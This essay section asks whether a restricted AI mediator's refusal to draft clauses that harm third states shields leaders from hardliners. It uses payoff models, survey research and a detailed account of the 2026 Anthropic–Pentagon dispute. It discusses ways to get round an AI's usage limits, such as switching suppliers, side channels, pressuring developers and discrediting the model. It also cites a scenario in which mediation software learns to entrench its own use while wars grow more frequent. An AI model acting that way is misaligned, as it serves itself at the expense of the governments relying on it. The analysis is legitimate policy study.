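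Parties to human-led talks can already choose their mediator, and some mediators demand less than others. *Peace Mediation in the Age of Geopolitical Contestation* (Ruohomäki, 2024) describes how the Gulf states, Turkey, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have entered a field that the UN and mainly Western countries used to dominate. The newcomers often aim for political stability instead of liberal democracy and tend to put citizens' economic well-being ahead of political rights. Oman stresses non-interference, Turkey would rather deal with governments than with civil society, and ASEAN avoids lecturing its members about human rights.

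This is evidence that less demanding mediators are available, but not that parties leave stricter ones to find them. Ruohomäki relies largely on conversations with officials and analysts in the mediating countries and does not measure why parties choose one mediator over another. Parties may choose a less demanding mediator for other reasons. For example, when China helped Iran and Saudi Arabia restore relations in March 2023, observers credited its economic leverage, which would have been useful whatever China's views on rights.

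Parties may be able to get round the refusal without leaving the strict mediator. Ruohomäki also describes "multimediation", the deliberate use of several overlapping mediation processes, some official and some not. A and B could keep the strict mediator for the border and ask a friendly government to mediate on the river, or let a private organisation work out the water terms discreetly. The leader would have kept her promise to use the mediator, but her hardliners would know that she had another channel and could blame her for not using it.

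Getting a rival draft from another AI is much easier than replacing the mediator. A member of A's parliament might get a water clause from another chatbot within hours, but B has not agreed to use that chatbot, so the draft is only a proposal for a side deal. To replace the mediator, both states would have to test the new system, trust its developer with their confidential positions and perhaps reopen terms they had already settled. A's ally could make this easier by supplying its own system and offering aid to both states if they used it.

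Switching to another mediator would be harder if A and B had promised to use no other, or if there were few alternatives. Ruohomäki notes that a handful of corporations in a few countries drive most AI development. If those companies all had a similar rule about outsiders, A's hardliners would gain little by switching.

### How the US government answered a supplier's limits

The 2026 dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a well-documented case of a government trying to escape an AI supplier's limits, though it did not concern mediation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

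The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. Claude's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

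On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on them, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

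Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It also said the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The two laws define the risk differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the second law required a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge did.

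As a result, the first designation remains blocked, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second law (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

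The exclusion covers only part of the government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering a cybersecurity model to vetted US public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud.

The department found another supplier almost at once, but removing Claude was slower and more awkward. Claude was widely used for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Hegseth had privately praised its "exquisite capabilities", and officials gave themselves about six months to remove it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, an under secretary was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that they were "very close". But Trump had told the public, "We don't need it, we don't want it". A's hardliners would have the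 same reason to make leaving the mediator sound easy, and most voters couldn't check whether it was.

It is also unclear whether the department escaped the limits or only the company that insisted on them. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in the OpenAI deal were "safety theater". If OpenAI's limits are as strict as they sound, A's hardliners might change mediators and still meet a similar refusal. But a government that objects only to a supplier's manner, or to its insistence on having a say, might accept the same limit from another supplier.

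The US government could drop Anthropic's model without anyone's consent. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer argued the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. But if A and B had both accepted the rule about outsiders in advance, A would break a promise to B by dropping the mediator, and B could walk out of the talks.

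Anthropic's two restrictions were terms in a contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the terms technically. A restricted mediator, by contrast, would itself decline to draft the clause. That makes the limit harder to ignore, but it also gives hardliners a more visible target.

Trump and Hegseth did not want cover, because they were the ones demanding that the limits be removed, so we can't learn from the dispute whether a supplier's refusal protects a leader from blame. But it does suggest that the excuse would be fragile if the rule about outsiders existed only in a developer's terms of use and A and B had never agreed to it.

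### Having the rule changed

Hardliners might prefer to have the developer change the rule, because the talks could then go on as before. Companies adjust their rules for important customers. Anthropic's terms for the defence department were already looser than its commercial terms, and it later agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, so Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

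Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also claimed that Anthropic had discussed exceptions to one of its two remaining limits. He said the company stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. If an AI mediator's developer made a similar offer, A's leader would lose most of her excuse, because her hardliners would ask whether she had called to request an exception.

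However, Anthropic also refused the same customer in public, and later told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Such a refusal would help a leader who needs cover, because it is evidence that the developer doesn't make exceptions for powerful customers. A's leader could ask the developer for a waiver, get a written refusal and publish it. But the defence department turned to another supplier when it couldn't get the terms it wanted. If the mediator is easy to replace, a rule without exceptions may only lead hardliners to switch to a different one.

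The ally may have more power over the rule than A does. If the developer is based in the ally's country, the ally's government can threaten to cancel its contracts or compel it by law, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. The mediator might then agree in April to draft the clause it had refused in March. The earlier statements by A's leader would look like excuses, even if she had known nothing about the change.

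A and B could make this harder by fixing the version of the mediator they use. The California court found that a deployed Claude model stays the same, and that Anthropic can't alter it remotely and has to train a new model to replace it. The two states could each keep a copy of the version they had tested and agree not to replace it unless both governments consented. More speculatively, they could hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in joint custody. But these measures fail if both governments want the clause. Requiring C's consent as well would prevent them from switching models to get it, although A's coalition would probably refuse to give C a veto.

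### Calling the mediator biased or foreign

Hardliners may find it easier to discredit the mediator than to get round it. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hegseth had called the company's concerns "understandable" three days earlier, according to an Anthropic official whose account the government did not dispute. So he could attack the company without denying that its concerns had some merit. A's hardliners could likewise say that a foreign company had taken control of the nation's water, without mentioning what would happen to C.

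Such an attack is easy to make and can damage the leader. People who regard the mediator as illegitimate will see less reason for her to accept its refusal, so she keeps more of the blame. They may also punish her for choosing it. The charge that the mediator is foreign would also be true for many pairs of states, because few countries produce the most capable AI systems.

Critics don't have to allege bad motives. The judges who upheld the second designation had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they still found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. A's defence ministry could likewise call the mediator a security risk because it refuses some requests by design, which would sound more respectable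 than a personal attack.

Kenya's experience with the International Criminal Court suggests that public support for an outside body can disappear quickly. *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions* (Chapman and Chaudoin, 2017) reports that in November 2010, nearly 80 percent of Kenyans were happy with the court's investigations into violence after the 2007 election. Early in 2011, the court charged several prominent politicians, and its approval fell sharply, especially in their home regions. Two of the accused formed an alliance, won the next national election largely on a platform opposing the court, and then used their offices to obstruct it.

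Those politicians faced criminal charges, so they had a much stronger motive to attack the court than A's hardliners would have to attack a mediator that only withholds a clause. Their supporters also had to choose between a foreign court and leaders they knew. The reaction to a mediator may therefore be milder. Still, the politicians turned the charges into an electoral advantage, and the head of a hardline party in A could try the same with a refusal by promising to take back the river.

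Chapman and Chaudoin tested a related idea in Kyrgyzstan, where fighting between ethnic Kyrgyz and Uzbeks had killed hundreds of people in 2010. In 2015, they surveyed 1,000 people about an ICC investigation. Of those who read about an investigation in an unnamed foreign country, 83 percent approved. Approval was roughly 10 percent lower among those who read about a possible investigation into the violence at home. The gap was largest in the regions where the violence had happened, and the reaction of the most victimised groups was among the strongest. Chapman and Chaudoin suggest that victims may fear upsetting a fragile peace.

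People in this experiment liked the principle more than its application to their own country, though nobody had attacked the court. A's leader should therefore be careful with polls taken before the talks. If 80 percent of her public agreed that treaties shouldn't harm outsiders, far fewer might agree when the rule meant their own border districts lost a river. A publicity campaign about the mediator wouldn't necessarily help either, since Kyrgyz respondents who knew about the ICC reacted no less negatively than others.

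Supporters of the Kyrgyz government reacted more negatively than others, probably because human rights groups had accused the government of complicity in the violence. A leader who hides her relief by complaining about the mediator runs a similar risk. She looks blameless for the refusal, but she is also telling her own supporters that the mediator is unfair. If she is too convincing, they may join the hardliners in demanding that she get rid of it.

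Attacks sometimes fail, particularly when they come from abroad. Ahn (2024), in *Foreign Leaders’ Impact on Attitudes Toward the WTO*, surveyed 2,311 South Koreans about a foreign leader who accused the WTO of favouring South Korea. When South Korea's president stayed neutral, the attack made respondents think less of the foreign leader and regard the WTO as more legitimate, whatever party they supported. When the president defended the WTO, only governing-party supporters reacted this way, while opposition supporters came to see the WTO as less legitimate. Ahn also analysed 8.3 million South Korean news comments and found the same general pattern, with weaker effects.

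By analogy, A's leader might gain if B's hardliners accused the mediator of favouring A. She would probably do better to stay quiet than to defend the mediator, because defending it could make it a party issue. The ally is a poorer match for Ahn's foreign leader, since it would complain that the mediator favoured C. Ahn's study also doesn't show how people react when politicians in their own country start the attack, which is the more likely problem in A. The best answer to those politicians may be the mediator's record, since they will find it harder to argue that it works for B if it has already refused B's clause about refugees.

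Courts can limit what a government does to a developer, but they are unlikely to preserve the leader's excuse. The California ruling protected Anthropic from unlawful punishment but did not require the defence department to buy Claude. A court in A might likewise stop the government from ruining the mediator's developer, while leaving it free to choose another mediator.

### How costly a way round has to be

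The payoff comparison can show how much these ways round matter. Suppose the water clause's value to hardliners is spread evenly between 0 and 10 units. Each hardliner excuses the leader only if he thinks A would lose more by getting round the mediator than the clause is worth to him. If they all punish her equally, the share who excuse her is s, the share of blame that shifts. As in the first comparison, M and p are 10, and k is 1.

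| Cost of the cheapest way round, as hardliners see it | s | Payoff with the restricted mediator | Choice of the −12 leader | Choice of the −7 leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | Restricted | Restricted |

The −12 leader would spare C even without the mediator, so the mediator changes what happens to the river only in the last row. These values of s are also optimistic, because some hardliners will blame the leader for choosing the mediator even if they see no way round its refusal now.

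Hardliners will look for the easiest way round the refusal, so blocking the others achieves little. A and B might make it very hard to replace the mediator or change its rule, but if a side letter costs only 0.5, the first row applies to the leader. An attack on the mediator makes the other replies easier, because fewer people in A will mind when the government ignores the mediator's refusal, but it doesn't produce the clause by itself.

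The hardliners also have to see the cost of leaving. If leaving would cost 5 units but they believe it would cost 2, the leader gets the cover in the second row. So she needs something to show them, such as a published promise to B or a donor's written condition that reconstruction money depends on keeping the mediator. But such a commitment would also raise k, and in the last row the −7 leader gains only if k stays below 2.

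Even if A would lose a lot by leaving the mediator now, it may lose less later. Rival AI systems improve, and the parties may no longer need the mediator once they have signed the settlement. A's hardliners could then ask for the river again, and the leader could no longer say that getting it would put the border settlement at risk. The mediator's refusal excuses her only while her hardliners and her ally can see that A would lose more by leaving the mediator, or changing its rule, than the clause is worth to them.

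## Does the prospect of cover make the mediator acceptable to both rival states?

A and B have to agree on a mediator, so one leader's preference for a restricted one isn't enough. A's leader may want cover against her hardliners' demands over the river, while B's leader may be happy to give his own hardliners what they ask for. Whether both accept the mediator depends on how their gains and losses compare, and on what each could get without it.

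### Two leaders, each with a clause to refuse

Suppose B's hardliners want a clause that lets B push a refugee population over the border into a fourth state, D. Each leader would sign the other's clause and has no other interest in it. The values from the first one-leader comparison apply to both leaders. The settlement is worth 10, a leader who refuses a clause alone loses 10 through punishment, the mediator deflects 60 percent of that punishment, and choosing the mediator reduces a leader's payoff by 1. A restricted mediator leaves each leader with 5. An unrestricted one leaves a leader with anything from 0 to 14, depending on what the clause is worth to that leader.

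| Value of the refugee clause to B's leader | B's change from restriction | If A's leader is at −12 and gains 5 | If A's leader is at −7 and gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | +5 | Both prefer restriction | Both prefer restriction |
| −7 | +2 | Both prefer restriction | Both prefer restriction |
| −3 | −2 | A can compensate B | Nothing left to share |
| 4 | −9 | A cannot compensate B | A cannot compensate B |

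Compensation makes a difference when A's leader is at −12 and B's is at −3. She gains 5 and he loses 2, which leaves 3 units to share. If a kilometre of the disputed strip is worth 1 unit to each of them, she could give up 3 kilometres in return for him accepting the restricted mediator. Compared with an unrestricted mediator, she would be 2 units better off and he would be 1 unit better off. If he wants his clause and is at 4, he loses 9, and no concession that leaves her better off would make up for it.

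In the one-leader comparison, a leader at −12 protected nobody by choosing a restricted mediator, because she would have refused the clause anyway. With two leaders, the choice does protect D. A's leader would still have spared C, but B's leader would have signed the refugee clause, and she persuades him to give it up by conceding 3 kilometres. She makes this concession to solve a problem in her own coalition.

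Land is an awkward concession for A's leader to offer, because her hardliners would see her giving up territory for a mediator that denies them the river. If she loses more than 2.5 units for each unit of value she gives B, she would lose more by giving him the 2 units he needs than she gains from the mediation. She would do better to offer something her hardliners don't care about, such as a customs arrangement that B's exporters want.

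B's leader also has a reason to exaggerate. If he is really at −7, he would accept the restricted mediator without a concession, but he can claim to be at −3 and ask for land. A's leader can do the same. Two leaders who privately want the rule may therefore hold out for concessions until the chance to adopt it has passed.

These gains also depend on an optimistic value for s, the share of blame that shifts. If s is 0.2, which is more defensible, a restricted mediator leaves each leader with 1. The −12 leader gains 1, the −7 leader loses 2 and the −3 leader loses 6. No pair gains overall unless both leaders would have refused their clauses anyway, so the choice of mediator would protect neither C nor D.

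Two leaders who both dislike their own clauses could more easily refuse each other's. Hardliners will readily believe that an enemy said no, and neither leader has to defend a machine. But A's hardliners may answer that B would say yes for a few more kilometres, whereas no concession would change the mediator's fixed rule. B's refusal also gives them a new grievance against the country their leader is trying to make peace with.

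### Preferring a mediator and accepting one

A leader can prefer an unrestricted mediator and still accept a restricted one. B's leader at 4 gets 14 with an unrestricted mediator and 5 with a restricted one. If only the restricted mediator is on offer, he compares 5 with the value of no deal, and he accepts if no deal is worth 0 to him.

A's leader may be able to force this choice on B's leader. At −12 she gets 0 from an unrestricted mediator, because she would refuse the water clause and take the full punishment, and 0 from no deal. She loses nothing by rejecting every unrestricted mediator, so B's leader should believe her threat to do so if he knows how she feels about the river. At −7 she would get 3 from an unrestricted mediator, so the threat would be less convincing. Either way, she has to show B's leader how much she dislikes the clause without letting her hardliners find out.

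The restricted AI mediator is less likely to be accepted if other mediators are available. Suppose the two states could instead use a human envoy who has no rule about outsiders but is less likely to get a settlement. Assume for simplicity that the AI mediator is certain to get one, and that this settlement is worth 5 to B's leader. For a leader at 4, a settlement through the envoy is worth 14, so the leader accepts the AI mediator only if the envoy's chance of success is below 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. For a leader at −3, a settlement through the envoy is worth 7, so the leader accepts the AI mediator if the envoy's chance is below about 71 percent.

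The value of the settlement matters a great deal here, whereas it made no difference in the one-leader comparison because the leader could get the settlement with either mediator. If the settlement is worth 20, B's leader at 4 gets 15 with the restricted mediator, and with the envoy he gets 24 times the envoy's chance. He now accepts the rule unless that chance is above 62.5 percent. Leaders who wish a restricted mediator had no rule could therefore still accept it if it were much better than its rivals at settling valuable disputes.

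Cover can help make the mediator acceptable even to a leader who wants the clause. With the settlement worth 10 and no cover, B's leader would suffer 10 units of punishment and lose another 1 for choosing the mediator, which leaves him at −1, so he would rather have no deal. He accepts if s is above 0.1. An s of 0.2 is therefore enough, although it is far too low to make him prefer the restricted mediator. If the settlement were worth 20, he would accept with no cover at all. Modest cover is therefore most useful when a settlement without the clause is only just worth signing.

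### What the rule covers, and when the states adopt it

Almost any border treaty affects someone outside it, because new crossings move trade and new fences move people. A broad definition of harm protects more outsiders, but it is also more likely to rule out something one of the leaders badly wants. Suppose each category of forbidden clause has a 10 percent chance of including something a given leader badly wants. The chance that neither leader loses such a clause is 81 percent with one category and about 35 percent with five.

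A narrow rule is easier to accept but can favor one side. If it covered only rivers, it would block A's clause and leave B's alone, and A's hardliners would say that B must have written it. Adding forced movements of people would restrict B too. The two leaders might therefore agree more easily on a rule that blocks something each side wants than on a shorter one that restricts only one of them.

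Leaders get more cover from a rule they adopt before anyone has demanded a particular clause. If the river has not come up, hardliners can't easily claim that the leader chose the rule to block a clause about it, and her choice reveals less about her views. But she also doesn't know what she is giving up. Suppose she expects one forbidden demand, and that if she dislikes it, she is equally likely to be at −12, −7 or −3. With s at 0.6, restriction then improves her payoff by about 1.7 units on average. If she likes the demand, at 4, she loses 9. She should agree early only if she thinks the chance of liking it is below about one in six.

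Early agreement can also rest on a mistake. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, warn that a mediator can sometimes close a deal whose terms look good to both sides but are bad for one of them. Their example is a bet, which both people expect to win. A and B might both accept the rule because each leader expects it to block the other country's hardliners more often than their own. The leader who is wrong will have a reason to leave when the refusals start.

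### Who writes the rule

If A and B write the rule together, A's hardliners can ask their leader why she signed it. If a foreign company writes it, she can say she had no part in it, but they can call it foreign interference. Either arrangement could turn out better for her. Suppose she faces 10 units of blame. A foreign rule shifts 60 percent of that but adds 4 units for choosing it, a net reduction of 2. A joint rule shifts 40 percent and adds 1 unit, a net reduction of 3. She would then choose the joint rule, even though it gives her less cover.

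Survey evidence from China suggests that the source of outside pressure matters. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked people about an imagined conflict with Japan. The responses suggest that China's leaders could calm the public by accepting UN mediation, while American military threats may make the public more hostile. The source doesn't fully explain this contrast, because a threat is much more offensive than a drafting rule. Still, a government choosing between a rule from a rival's ally and one from the UN would have good reason to choose the UN's.

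The two states could also borrow an existing rule. The UN's 1997 convention on international watercourses requires states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to others that share a river. If the mediator's rule repeated that text, A's leader could say that neither she nor a technology company had invented it. A and B would need a different text for refugees.

### Proving the refusal without exposing the leader

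A's hardliners won't excuse their leader unless they believe that the mediator refused the clause. The obvious proof is a record of the talks, but a record can also hurt her. C and the donors would learn from it that A had tried to cut off C's water, and her hardliners might learn that she had hardly pushed for the clause.

Human mediators have used this kind of exposure to put pressure on the parties. The American secretary of state, James Baker, was trying to get Israel, Syria and the Palestinians to attend the Madrid peace conference of October 1991. He repeatedly threatened to tell the press who was to blame if the effort failed, which he called leaving a dead cat on that party's doorstep. Siniver (2022), in *The Power to Blame as a Source of Leverage*, argues that such a threat works only if the mediator saves it for last, the target believes it, and the target is in a weak position.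 Baker's targets were weak because Israel was waiting for $10 billion in American loan guarantees, Syria had lost its Soviet patron, and the Palestine Liberation Organization was close to bankruptcy.

Presidents Obama and Trump failed when they tried the same thing. According to Siniver, both blamed leaders who had little reason to give in, and did so before negotiations had properly begun. Benjamin Netanyahu boasted of resisting Obama's pressure to stop building settlements, which pleased his supporters. A's leader might also gain at home from a public record that showed her demanding the river and a foreign machine refusing, but the same record would hurt her abroad.

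An AI mediator has no loan guarantees to withhold, so its blame would carry weight only if the people reading its records had money or troops of their own. Leaders have good reason to consider this when they choose a mediator. But Siniver also argues that a mediator can threaten only one party at a time, because blaming both makes the threat look desperate. If A and B agreed that the mediator would report the requests it refused from both states in the same neutral form, it would have little leverage over either, and both might find it easier to accept.

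A's leader wants the mediator to do the reverse of Baker's tactic and take the blame, so that the parties can save face at home. Siniver calls this scapegoating and gives Lord Carrington's mediation in Rhodesia in 1979 as an example. A human who agrees to this may change his mind if a party angers him. A developer could reduce that risk by building a mediator that never comments on who was at fault, but that would not stop the company's staff from talking.

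Confidentiality also helps the negotiation itself. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows why with a model in which each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak. To apply the model to the 100-kilometre strip, suppose each side has a 40 percent chance of being strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the strip's value. In a war between equals, each side would expect the equivalent of 40 kilometres. In a war between a strong side and a weak one, the strong side would expect 60 and the weak side 20.

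If the leaders talk directly, a weak leader who admits his weakness to a strong rival gets only 40 kilometres, so he is tempted to bluff. To deter bluffing, the talks must sometimes collapse into war when both sides claim to be strong. A mediator who hears each side in private can reduce what a weak leader loses by being honest. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes recommends a 60–40 split and sometimes an equal one. A strong leader who is offered an equal split can't tell whether her rival is weak or strong. Compared with accepting the split, war would bring her 10 kilometres more if he is weak and 10 less if he is strong. The mediator sets the odds of each recommendation so that she has no reason to fight.

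Let x be the chance that two strong sides settle, and y the chance that a strong side and a weak one get an equal split. The mediator has to meet two conditions:

```
Strong side accepts an equal split:     0.6 × y × 10  =  0.4 × x × 10
Weak side gains nothing by bluffing:    46 + 4y  =  44 - 6y + 12x

Private mediation:   x = 0.375, y = 0.25   chance of war = 0.16 × 0.625 = 10%
Direct talks:        x = 0.167, y = 0      chance of war = 0.16 × 0.833 = 13%
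```

Direct talks have to meet only the condition about bluffing, because neither side can be left uncertain about the other. In this model, an arbitrator who could enforce her decisions would do no better than the mediator. But the mediator has to be able to commit to giving up in some cases, and Hörner and colleagues think that without this commitment mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. A programmed mediator might easily keep this commitment, if two governments were willing to use a system designed to let their talks fail sometimes.

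The model's reasoning probably applies here too, although the model has no hardliners and its secret is military strength rather than a leader's dislike of a clause. If B or her own coalition can read what she tells the mediator, A's leader won't say that she would be glad to lose the water clause. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* uses another formal model and finds that parties can fail to make the best concessions when they fear that their concessions could be used against them later. A permanent transcript would increase that fear.

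The two governments could publish more or less of the record:

| What A and B publish | What A's hardliners learn | Main danger for A's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what she tells them | They think she invented the refusal |
| A notice that the mediator refused a clause on the river | The clause is unavailable | They say she never asked for it |
| The same notice, with A named as the state that asked | She asked, and the mediator refused | C and the donors can prove what A wanted |
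| A full transcript | How hard she tried | They see her relief, and B sees her private positions |

The unnamed notice looks like the best compromise. Everyone would guess that A had asked, since only A wants the diversion, but a guess gives C weaker evidence than a signed record does. A and B could also let the public use a copy of the mediator that knows nothing about the talks. A's hardliners could then submit the water clause themselves and see the copy refuse it, but they could also keep rewording it without limit, looking for a version that passes.

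### Leaders who answer to voters and leaders who answer to a few

The argument so far applies even if B is not a democracy. In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, Hyde and Saunders (2020) cite recent research showing that democratic and autocratic leaders can often face similar limits at home. Nikita Khrushchev did not answer to voters, but his colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police.

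A ruling committee is harder to fool than an electorate. Its members can read the negotiators' cables, and some may have sat in on the talks, so they know about as much as A's ally does. A leader who fears them may therefore get very little cover, even if he needs it badly. If refusing alone still carries a penalty of 10 but the mediator shifts only a tenth of the blame, even a leader at −12 gets 0 with either mediator.

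A dictator who controls the security services and fills every important post himself may not need cover. Suppose he would lose only 2 units by refusing the refugee clause, and he dislikes the clause by more than that. He refuses it alone and keeps 8, whereas with a restricted mediator and s at 0.2 he gets 7.4. He has no reason to ask for the rule, but he loses so little from it that he might go along with a rival who needs it. If A's leader values the clause at −12, she gains 1 unit from the same mediator, just enough to make up for his loss of 0.6. If the dictator instead wants the clause and values it at 4, he loses 6.6, which is more than she can make up.

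Even autocrats have reason to pay attention to the public. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, which found that empty threats expose the Chinese government to disapproval. If a leader hides her relief by loudly demanding a clause she expects the mediator to refuse, then drops the demand, people may punish her for bluffing as well as for losing the clause.

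Control of the news may help an autocrat shift blame. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its options for compromise, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion. Such a government could report the mediator's refusal at length and keep critics from asking why the leader had agreed to the mediator. A's leader can't stop her country's newspapers from asking that, so she may need cover more than an autocrat does and find it harder to get.

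The type of government is only a rough guide to what leaders lose by backing down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries also affect that loss. Before offering B's leader anything for his agreement, A's negotiators would need to know who could remove him and how much those people knew about the talks.

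### Does cover mislead citizens?

Citizens can judge a leader only if they know what she decided. If A's leader welcomes the mediator's refusal but tells voters that her hands are tied, her statement may be literally true, but it misleads them about what happened. Obscuring responsibility, the service Beardsley describes, helps her by making her harder to judge.

An AI mediator could make the problem worse. Critch and Russell use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for large-scale harm from AI that no single group is accountable for creating. They also imagine a company whose mediation software learns to increase its own use. It settles small disputes to the satisfaction of individual officials while making the agreements between their governments ever more complex. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars become more frequent. If leaders in that world also routinely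 blamed the mediator for whatever their voters disliked, the voters would have little chance of finding out what had gone wrong.

Publishing the rule and having parliament approve it before the talks would answer much of the objection. Citizens would know which terms the mediator will not draft, and could punish the legislators who voted for the rule. A's leader could then usefully and truthfully say that the country had decided in advance not to accept such terms.

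Even with approval in advance, a leader who foresees that the rule will lose the country a river can keep quiet about it while others vote for the general principle. Openness also reduces cover, because people who know the rule will trace the mediator's refusal back to the leader who recommended it. She keeps any protection that comes from sharing the decision with parliament or persuading people that the rule is right, but loses the protection that depended on people not understanding what she had done.

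Another defence is that the people of C have no vote in A, so stronger accountability at home could leave them worse off. This is a serious argument for limiting what A and B may do to outsiders, but not for letting the leader mislead her own citizens about the limit, since she could defend it openly. The best case for allowing her some evasion is that she might lose office by being honest, and her successor might take the water. But any leader who is sure she knows what foreigners need could make the same case for almost any deception.

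The argument also assumes that the rule serves outsiders, but they have no more say over its wording than over A's elections. A company's staff may have decided what counts as harm, and voters in A, B and C cannot remove them. A and B could at least let neighbouring states comment on the definition before adopting it, without giving them a veto over the treaty.

A and B could allow some accountability later by sealing a full record of the talks and opening it after ten years, so that citizens eventually learned who had asked for what and who had been relieved. This would keep most of the cover while the settlement was fragile. But a leader who expects her words to become public may confide less in the mediator, and she will probably have left office by the time the record opens.
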